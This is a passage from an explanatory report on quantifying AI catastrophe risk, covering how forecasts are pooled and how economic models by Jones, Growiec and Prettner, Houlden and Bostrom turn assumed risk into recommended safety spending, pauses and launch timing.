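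There are good theoretical results in favour of extremizing, but they don't settle whether to extremize estimates of AI risk. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremizing a pooled forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, proves that extremizing can beat plain averaging, but for forecasts of quantities rather than of probabilities. If the two experts in the example had read the same evidence, 25 percent would already be right. People who estimate AI risk read many of the same papers and one another's forecasts, so an analyst has little reason to extremize their estimates in either direction.

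### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average has an even larger effect when forecasters break the risk into steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe if someone builds AGI. The essay won third prize in a contest for arguments that might change the views of the funder Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

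Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They estimated six steps adapted from Joe Carlsmith's model, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The averages, which are geometric means of odds, were:

- 97.2 percent that people have strong incentives to build and use AGI
- 72.8 percent that aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
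- 62.5 percent that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task
- 85.1 percent that AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage
- 57.0 percent that it goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity
- 87.2 percent that this is an existential catastrophe

The product is 18.7 percent. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall risk, their average was 23.2 percent.

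Bates then treated the disagreement among respondents as uncertainty about each step. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One low answer was enough to make a product low, because no other answer could exceed 100 percent. About half the products were therefore below 3 percent, although a few were very high. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.7 percent, but Bates used the geometric mean of odds, 1.6 percent, as the headline estimate.

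Using the geometric mean is hard to defend if each simulation represents a way the world might be. The risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the simulations. Those simulations alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6 percent. Bates replied to critics that the spread matters more than any average and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean. The essay is right that low-risk worlds can outnumber high-risk ones even when the average is high. But a ministry that must decide before it knows which world it is in should use the arithmetic mean.

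Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. Imagine one forecaster who gives 10 percent at all six steps and another who gives 99 percent. Their own products are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a computer draws each step from either forecaster at random, the average product is only 2.6 percent, because nearly every draw includes some of the first forecaster's doubts. Mixing assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Bates found only modest correlations in the survey and later worked out what happens without mixing:

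| Products of the six steps | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or seven, while the mixing changes it by less than a factor of two. If all the risk fell in the illustrative programme's decade, a baseline risk of 1.6 percent would justify one round of spending, 9.7 percent would justify four, and 17.3 percent would justify five.

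The 2.3 percent is also about a tenth of the 23.2 percent that the same people gave directly, under the same rule. Bates thinks this is because people are bad at judging chains of uncertain steps by intuition. They may equally be bad at judging the individual steps, for example because they stay near 50 percent to avoid seeming overconfident, or forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won, and titotal suspects that Silver overlooked how much success at one stage raises the chance of success at the next.

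The 1.6 percent also depends on a few respondents. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each step, the estimate rose to about 7 percent. An analyst who wants a probability from this survey would do better to use one of the arithmetic means, though the respondents came from communities where concern about AI is common.

### Averaging opposed views and borrowed numbers

In the eight-week discussion, the concerned side ended at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean is 10.1 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7 percent. Neither matches what either side believes, but that alone is not a reason to reject them. If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, 50 percent is the right forecast for heads even though the true chance is 0 or 100 percent.

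Averaging risk estimates separately from estimates of a programme's effectiveness can mislead, because people who disagree about the risk usually disagree about the remedy too. Suppose sceptics put the risk at 0.12 percent and think a programme would remove half of it, while the concerned side puts it at 20 percent and thinks the programme would remove a fiftieth. The sceptics expect the programme to cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points and the concerned side by 0.4, for an average of 0.23. An analyst who averages the risks and the effectiveness separately gets 10.06 percent times 26 percent, or 2.6 percentage points, which overstates the benefit elevenfold. The analyst should calculate the net benefit under each view and then average the results.

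Averaging can also produce a substantial risk estimate from ignorance. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a danger puts a 1 percent chance on its probability being between 10 and 100 percent, another 1 percent on its being between 1 and 10 percent, and so on down through a hundred bands. The average is 0.43 percent, higher than the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI. Nearly all of that average comes from the top band, which the person included only because they could not rule it out.

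Estimates that share a source can also distort the combined figure. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's rough guess of 5 percent could become a consensus as others defer to it. In the worked example, suppose three more people adopt the researchers' 5 percent without learning anything new. The arithmetic mean rises from 1.83 to 3.4 percent, the geometric mean of odds from 0.62 to 1.8 percent, and the median from 0.38 to 5 percent. All three rules now support the programme. To account for shared information, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) separates what everyone knew at the start, what each expert knows privately, and what the experts all know but the decision maker does not.

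An analyst can't tell from the forecasts alone how much information the forecasters share. Suppose a dealer gives one card each to three players from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players privately tell the analyst that the third has a 50 percent chance of winning. The third player is certain to win, because either of the first two would have said 0 if they held the king. Every averaging rule still gives 50 percent. If the analyst asked the players for their reasons, they would get the right answer without any pooling rule.

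### Alternatives to a single figure

titotal thinks estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. A ministry that agrees can still report a range. In the worked example it would run from 0.12 to 5 percent, and the programme's net benefit from −$3.0 trillion to +$13.6 trillion. This is honest about the disagreement, but it leaves the minister without a recommendation.

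Decision theorists have developed rules for ambiguity, where no single probability is justified. Under a worst-case rule, the ministry compares options using the least favourable probability in the range, here 5 percent. The expected loss is then $170 trillion without the programme and $156.4 trillion with it, including its cost, so the ministry funds it. Under a rule called minimax regret, the ministry chooses the option whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Funding the programme wastes up to $3.0 trillion and rejecting it forgoes up to $13.6 trillion, so the ministry funds it under this rule too.

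These rules still weight the forecasts implicitly. For a programme like this one, the worst-case rule is equivalent to using only the highest forecast, and minimax regret is equivalent to using the arithmetic mean of the highest and lowest, here 2.56 percent, and ignoring those in between. Both results therefore depend heavily on whose forecasts the analyst includes. If the range ran from Yann LeCun's 0.01 percent to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95 percent, either rule would approve almost any safety programme.

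Showing the result for each camp is more useful. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent, the illustrative programme loses $3.0 trillion, and at the concerned side's 20 percent it gains $64.6 trillion. The programme therefore breaks even if the concerned side has about a 4.4 percent chance of being right. A minister may find it easier to judge whether that chance is at least 1 in 23 than to choose a probability of catastrophe. The calculation assumes that all the risk falls within the programme's decade. If only a tenth of each side's risk does, the break-even chance rises to about 50 percent.

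## How recommended safety spending changes with the assumed risk

Jones's spending model gives a recommended safety budget for any baseline risk. He mostly used 1 percent, but an analyst can solve the same equation for 0.38 percent or 50 percent.

### The equation behind Jones's budgets

Jones imagines a typical person facing one dangerous period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. Until then, the person spends a share s of income on safety work and consumes the rest. Everybody pays the same share, so s is also the share of GDP that the country spends on safety. The person cares only about their own future.

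Spending lowers the risk along an exponential curve:

**risk after spending = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × exp(−α × s)**

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, and φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, which Jones sets at one half. α measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, which makes α equal to 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, for a ten-year period. In Jones's slides from August 2025, a year's GDP therefore cuts a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money would bring it below 0.5 percent.

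The more consumption a person gives up, the more they value an extra dollar of it. Jones sets the risk aversion parameter at 2, so that value is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − s)², where s is the share of income given up. If the person gives up half their income, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them as before.

The person keeps paying until the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as it would have been as consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

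**u′(c) = −δ′(s) × β × V**

On the left, u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption now. On the right, −δ′(s) is how much a little more spending lowers the risk, V is the value of remaining life after the dangerous period, and β discounts V because it lies in the future.

To put a number on V, Jones starts from $10 million per life, which is about 180 times American consumption per person of $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after the dangerous decade, which lowers the 180 to 135. Discounting at about 1 percent a year for ten years lowers it to 122. Multiplying 6.93 by one half and by 122 gives 423, and the condition becomes

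**exp(6.93 × s) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²**

At a 1 percent risk, both sides are about 3.0 when s is 0.158, so the recommended budget is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years.

| Baseline risk | Recommended share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.24% | 0 | 0.24% |
| 0.38% | 5.3% | 0.32% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
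| 5% | 33% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 40% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 55% | 25.6% |

The rows for 0.5, 1 and 2 percent match Jones's published results, and the others come from solving the same equation.

### Where the budget reaches zero and where it levels off

With no spending, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 423 times the risk. If the risk is below 1 in 423, or about 0.24 percent, even the first dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety spending. Jones gives a shortcut for this condition that uses 5 instead of 6.93, which raises the threshold to about 0.33 percent.

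The threshold exists because the first dollar on an exponential curve has only a limited effect. Jones also offers a rougher calculation in which a 1 percent increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. For a 1 percent risk, he multiplies 0.01 by 1 percent and by 180 to get 1.8 percent of GDP. In that version, the budget shrinks roughly in proportion to the risk and never reaches zero. An analyst who thinks the first few billion dollars would go to exceptionally good projects therefore shouldn't take the threshold literally.

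The recommended budget rises steeply just above the threshold, where the first extra 0.1 percentage point of risk adds about 4 percent of GDP. At a baseline risk of 50 percent, a full extra percentage point adds less than 0.2 percent of GDP. Each doubling of the risk adds 6 to 8 percent of GDP, so moving from 0.5 to 1 percent risk raises the budget about as much as moving from 25 to 50 percent.

Raising the assumed risk from 0.1 to 1 percent raises the recommended budget from nothing to 15.8 percent of GDP. Raising it from 5 to 50 percent adds more, 22 percent of GDP, but that takes a 45-point rise in risk and increases the budget by only two thirds. Whether the risk is 20 or 40 percent makes much less proportional difference to the budget than whether it is 0.3 or 0.6 percent.

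The budget levels off partly because each further dollar removes less risk and partly because people have less left to live on. At an assumed risk of 50 percent, the country would spend more than half of its GDP for ten years and still face a one in four chance of extinction, since Jones assumes that money can remove only half of the risk. In this upper range, the answers to some questions about safety spending hardly depend on the assumed risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from its research on stronger models, and gets the same answer at a baseline risk of 25 percent as at 75 percent.

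### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's baseline budget fails the cost-benefit test applied to the illustrative programme. On his figures, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Yet the recommended spending from the equation is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This totals about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person, for a cut of a third of a percentage point, worth $33,000. Even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, less than the recommended spending.

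The trouble lies in how the equation treats the ten-year period. The effectiveness number, 6.93, credits the person with ten years of spending. The cost side charges for only one of those years, because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and weighs it against a single year's consumption. Charging for all ten years divides 423 by ten:

**exp(6.93 × s) = 42.3 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²**

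Each budget in the table then applies to a risk ten times as high. The minimum risk that justifies any spending rises from 0.24 percent to about 2.4 percent, so the best budget at a 1 percent risk is zero. The best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk, and 33 percent at a 50 percent risk.

Recommended spending still starts at zero, then rises steeply and gradually levels off as the assumed risk increases. But the steep rise now occurs between about 2 and 10 percent instead of below 1 percent. The medians of several expert surveys fall in that range, so the choice of survey matters more than it does in Jones's own results, and the choice between 0.1 and 1 percent matters less. A 1 percent risk could still justify safety spending, but only if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes in his baseline case.

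### Superforecasters and AI researchers in the same equation

The table shows the recommended budget for the two best-known medians under different assumptions about timing. Budgets are calculated first with Jones's equation as published and then with all ten years of cost included. Both calculations treat the researchers' 5 percent as a risk of extinction alone.

| Forecast and timing | Risk in the decade | Share of GDP, as published | Share of GDP, full cost |
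|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Superforecasters, all in this decade | 0.38% | 5.3% | 0 |
| AI researchers, 5% over 100 years, spread evenly | 0.51% | 8.6% | 0 |
| AI researchers, 60% of it in this decade | 3% | 27% | 2.7% |
| AI researchers, all in this decade | 5% | 33% | 8.3% |

Under the published equation, with the risk spread evenly over time, a ministry that trusts the superforecasters spends nothing, because their estimate is below the threshold. One that trusts the AI researchers, whose estimate is above it, spends 8.6 percent of GDP, or about $2.7 trillion a year. If all the risk falls in this decade, both estimates are above the threshold.

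When the cost covers all ten years, the superforecasters' figure stays below the threshold no matter when the risk falls. The AI researchers' figure exceeds it only if nearly half of the century's risk falls in this decade. Even this comparison may overstate the risk, because under Redwood Research's guess about the death toll, the researchers' 5 percent is equivalent to a 2.5 percent risk of extinction. The recommended budget would then be only 0.6 percent of GDP, even if all of that risk fell in this decade.

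### The risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept

Jones asks only how much to spend on safety, while Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether society should want advanced AI at all. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. They define transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people.

In their account an AI catastrophe depends on four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI cannot be corrected when its goals later turn out to be harmful. The total is

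**p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄**

Nobody, as far as the two economists know, has asked experts for these four numbers. They therefore made up values that reproduce well-known estimates:

| Growiec and Prettner's name for the scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
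| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The third scenario represents Elon Musk's estimate and the fourth represents the superforecasters'. In both, the chance of doom after a takeover is 19 percent. The total chance of doom differs fortyfold only because a takeover is very likely in one scenario and very unlikely in the other. The two scenarios are therefore equally dangerous for a planner who has to decide whether to let a takeover happen.

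The planner compares a world without a takeover, where consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI runs the economy and consumption grows at 30 percent a year but everyone may die at once. With future wellbeing discounted at 3 percent a year, the largest acceptable risk depends almost entirely on the risk aversion parameter. If the parameter is 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent. The limit falls to 0.28 percent at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 1 in 87,000 at 2.

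The drop is so sharp because wellbeing has a ceiling when the parameter is above 1. People already close to that ceiling would gain little from even a thousandfold increase in consumption, but they would lose all their future wellbeing if they died. With a parameter of 1 or less, wellbeing can keep rising without limit as consumption grows, so a huge increase in consumption can compensate for a large chance of death.

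The timing of the danger also matters. At 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the immediate risk were 0.003 percent, the planner would accept up to a 1.2 percent chance that an uncorrectable AI would kill everyone 50 years later. If the danger kept growing as people became richer, the planner would never go ahead.

The 0.28 percent limit, however, depends heavily on the assumed subsistence level. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and measure today's consumption as a multiple of it. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000. At American consumption of $56,000 a year, that puts subsistence at little more than $1 a year and today's population within half a percent of the maximum possible wellbeing. If subsistence took a thousand times as much, around $1,200 a year, the acceptable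 risk would rise from 0.28 to about 9 percent. The planner would then accept a 5 percent danger after a takeover, for example.

### Paying to remove a small risk

Growiec and Prettner then suppose nobody can stop AI development, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it safe. They report results for a risk aversion parameter of 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost all consumption. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

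Their most quoted finding is that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate justifies paying at least 10 percent of consumption a year. They assume here a 1 percent chance of extinction at the moment of takeover and another 1 percent chance 50 years later. The planner would pay 25 percent of consumption with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, and about 12 percent under the least favourable combination of growth and discounting they tried.

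But LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 percent, while the planner in this example faces a risk of about 2 percent, some two hundred times higher. Growiec and Prettner account for the difference by assuming that LeCun thinks a takeover is very unlikely, then calculating what the planner would pay if one happened. The finding therefore shows that a 2 percent risk justifies a large payment, which is much less surprising. The minimum payment also falls from about 12 to about 5 percent if subsistence is set at $1,200 a year.

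For an immediate risk that applies with certainty to the planner's world, their method reduces to a short formula, again with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate:

**share of consumption = 1 − exp(−20.8 × risk)**

About half of the 20.8 reflects the value of being alive at today's level of consumption, and the rest reflects the growth that extinction would prevent. At a risk of 0.38 percent, the planner would pay 7.6 percent of consumption a year. At 0.01 percent, the planner would pay 0.2 percent, a fiftieth of the 10 percent minimum in the LeCun example.

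Growiec and Prettner's payment never reaches zero because it is the most that the planner would pay to remove the whole risk, and removing any risk is worth something. Jones finds a threshold because he considers what safety work costs and how well it works, which Growiec and Prettner do not. His own figure for willingness to pay, like theirs, has no threshold, since a person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk would pay $1,000 to avoid a 0.01 percent risk.

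Growiec and Prettner's planner also has more to lose, because they count an endless future in which consumption grows by 30 percent a year, while Jones counts the rest of one person's life at roughly today's standard of living. If that growth is unlikely to last long, the payment should be smaller at every level of risk.

A ministry that wants to apply their result to an actual programme has to account for how much of the risk the programme would remove. If it removes a tenth of a 0.38 percent risk, the most the planner would pay for it falls from 7.6 to about 0.8 percent of consumption a year. Their result holds up better than Jones's under a low risk estimate, but mainly because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk.

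Real people may also react to a high risk in the opposite way from the people in these models. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient because they are less likely to live to enjoy the future. A greater threat then gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. This could help explain why societies spend little on catastrophic risks, but it is a poor guide for a ministry, whose task is to protect people's future even when they discount it.

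### Budgets far beyond experience

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an essay that extends Jones's model, estimates current American spending on AI safety at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Jones's baseline budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would be about $4.9 trillion a year, at least 2,400 times as much. Private donors spend even less. The grantmaker Longview directed a little over $60 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

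Past spending therefore can't show what spending a year's GDP would do to the risk. Jones assumes it would remove half of the removable part, but that is a guess about a sum more than ten thousand times larger than the country has ever spent on the problem in a year. The guess could be wrong in either direction. The first few billion dollars might pay for the most useful research and leave little for the rest of the money to achieve. Or the field might run out of trained people long before it ran out of money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The number has grown since then, but it is still far below what a budget of trillions would require.

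Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a rich country can bear a large loss to protect lives. But that loss came mostly from closing businesses and staying at home, which required no new researchers, so the comparison is more relevant to slowing AI development than to setting a research budget.

On the last slide, Jones suggests that a much smaller sum, $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. This is still at least fifty times current spending. A ministry can check it against the original cost-benefit formula. Over ten years the spending comes to $1 trillion, so with American lives valued at $3,400 trillion as before, it has to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even. At a baseline of 5 percent, that means removing 0.6 percent of the risk. Jones's curve implies that the spending would remove 1.1 percent,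 so it would more than break even. At a baseline of 1 percent, it would have to remove 2.9 percent of the risk, nearly three times what the curve implies, and at 0.38 percent it would have to remove 7.7 percent, about seven times what the curve implies.

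## How recommended slowdown changes with the assumed risk

A government can also reduce the danger by slowing or stopping AI development. Whether it should depends on how likely disaster is and how good safe AI would be.

Before he built his spending model, Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. The derivation below follows the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

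### Jones's stopping rule

Suppose that each year of running the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption is c = c₀ × exp(g × T), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−δ × T). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. A planner then chooses T to maximize

**expected wellbeing = exp(−δ × T) × u(c₀ × exp(g × T))**

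Here u(c) is the wellbeing from a year of life at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) through higher consumption and costs δ × u(c) through the chance of losing everything. The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives

**u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ**

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today. $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, and Jones puts consumption per person at around $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

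With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the right side is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from six to ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the risk aversion parameter. If it is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises very slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. At a 2 percent annual risk, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so the planner never turns the AI on.

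Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent figures as "completely made up". The table adds other annual risks by solving the same equation.

| Annual risk while AI runs | Years of use, parameter 1 | Total risk | Years of use, parameter 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.4% | 190 | 53% | 13 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

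The cut-off is about 1.67 percent a year in both cases, which is the growth rate divided by 6. Below the cut-off, a planner with a parameter of 2 uses a safer AI for longer but never accepts a total risk above about 5.4 percent. A planner with logarithmic utility runs a safer AI for so much longer that the total risk increases. Growth of 10 percent a year for 940 years is implausible, but the pattern is still a reason to distrust logarithmic utility here. Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with logarithmic utility, if offered infinite consumption, would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

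### A risk that comes only once

Many published estimates give a total chance of extinction, which does not fit a model that needs a risk per year of use. Jones's second model uses a one-time risk instead. The planner adopts AI permanently or not at all, and goes ahead if the risk is below

**cut-off = 1 − (wellbeing without AI ÷ wellbeing with safe AI)**

If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, the cut-off is 35 percent with a risk aversion parameter close to 1, 4.9 percent with a parameter of 2, and 1.9 percent with a parameter of 3. Because of the ceiling on wellbeing, even infinite consumption would raise the cut-offs for parameters of 2 and 3 to only 7.1 and 2.6 percent.

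Better health raises the cut-off far more. If AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cut-off with a parameter of 2 goes from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of dying.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. Houlden (2024), in an essay also titled *The AI Dilemma*, spreads the risk over time and lets the economy keep growing at 2 percent a year without AI, so the planner gives up much less by stopping. With a 1 percent annual risk and nearly logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total risk falls from about 31 to 14 percent. At the same annual risk, a planner with a utility parameter of 2 runs the AI for four and a half years in Jones's model but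 never starts it in Houlden's at any discount rate below 7 percent.

Houlden also asks whether to pause before starting. In this version, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers its annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the risk falls to 0.9 percent or the discount rate is low. It raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 percent in less favourable ones.

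Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results favoured a pause only if the risk fell quickly and either consumption kept its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found local optima instead of the best option overall. This is an easy error to make if a short pause is worse than none but a long one is better. Houlden said that pauses are worthwhile in further cases when the code is corrected, so the original table makes pausing look worse than it is.

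### Bostrom's launch date

Longer life is the main prize for Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

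**(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

That comparison assumes the choice is now or never. Bostrom next allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year and people keep dying of other causes. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

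**risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is today's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the formula gives 18.6 percent. At that level, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. A loss of about 2 points would offset this gain, because one person in 40 would die before a launch that had an 81 percent chance of success.

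The table shows Bostrom's recommended waits for several starting risks, with the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the last column.

| Yearly fall in risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | None | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
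| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

This table gives 31.4 years where Bostrom's gives 14.3, which is a misprint. A reader found the error by recalculating the results in a comment under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula does give 31.4.

Once the starting risk is above the launch level, it determines how long to wait but not what risk to accept. With 10 percent yearly progress, each doubling of the starting risk adds 6.6 years, the time that research needs to halve it again. Bostrom finds nearly the same pattern in a fuller version of the model, in which people discount the future at 3 percent a year, life after the launch is twice as good, and each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before:

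| Starting risk | Wait, with 10% yearly progress | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 95% | 14.1 years | 21.6% |

Analysts who assume initial risks of 50 percent and 95 percent would recommend launch dates almost six years apart, but the risks they would accept at launch differ by only one percentage point. They could agree today to forbid a launch until the risk falls to about 20 percent. This rule would only postpone the argument over the probability, since someone would still have to estimate the risk later, but by then researchers would have the actual system to study. The speed of safety research affects the accepted risk much more than the initial risk does. If research halves the risk every year, the planner waits until it is about 4 percent.

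Bostrom does not offer these dates as policy advice. He summarizes the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards very capable AI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. He also lists ways a real pause could backfire: development could move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, hardware could keep improving during the pause, letting AI leap ahead when it ends, or a temporary ban could become permanent. His models leave out these risks, as well as the chance that a badly timed launch starts a war.

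### Objections to the 97 percent cut-off

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader in the same online discussion pointed out that the now-or-never rule would endorse killing 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The reader added that most people would find this horrifying, but that anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is worse, because the survivors of a mass killing could rebuild.

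Bostrom replied that the cut-off shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what the simple model omits. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The reader answered that the later models make the same trade-off at lower levels of risk. For example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 5 percent yearly progress, the best launch date comes when the risk is still 32 percent.

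Bostrom fairly defends the arithmetic, but he concedes that it cannot settle how much risk to take. The same problem affects any valuation that adds up expected deaths, including the one for the illustrative programme. Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, but Jones acknowledges that many people would not, which could justify lower cut-offs.

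In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to counting only people now alive. He finds this approach striking coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make the case for caring about the distant future, and he thinks Bostrom's disclaimers let him avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Haggstrom also argues that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told critics in the online discussion that he regards counting only living people as a possible part of a wider view, not as the correct view.

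The restriction to people alive today matters a great deal, because they bear all the harm of a delay while future generations share the benefit of a safer launch. Another reader tested this by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the recommended wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the formula gives a drop in the risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Under this assumption, none of the cases in Bostrom's table still called for an immediate launch.

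Giving weight to future generations doesn't favour caution in every model, however. In one variant, Jones gives them almost full weight and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate. The cut-off then rises above 90 percent, because all those future people would live longer too. But his planner must adopt AI now or never have it. If waiting can make AI safer, people born in later centuries lose little from a delay of a few decades and gain a much better chance of existing. Haggstrom's objection is therefore strongest where the choice is between launching now and later, as in Bostrom's main models.

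### Why the advice changes suddenly

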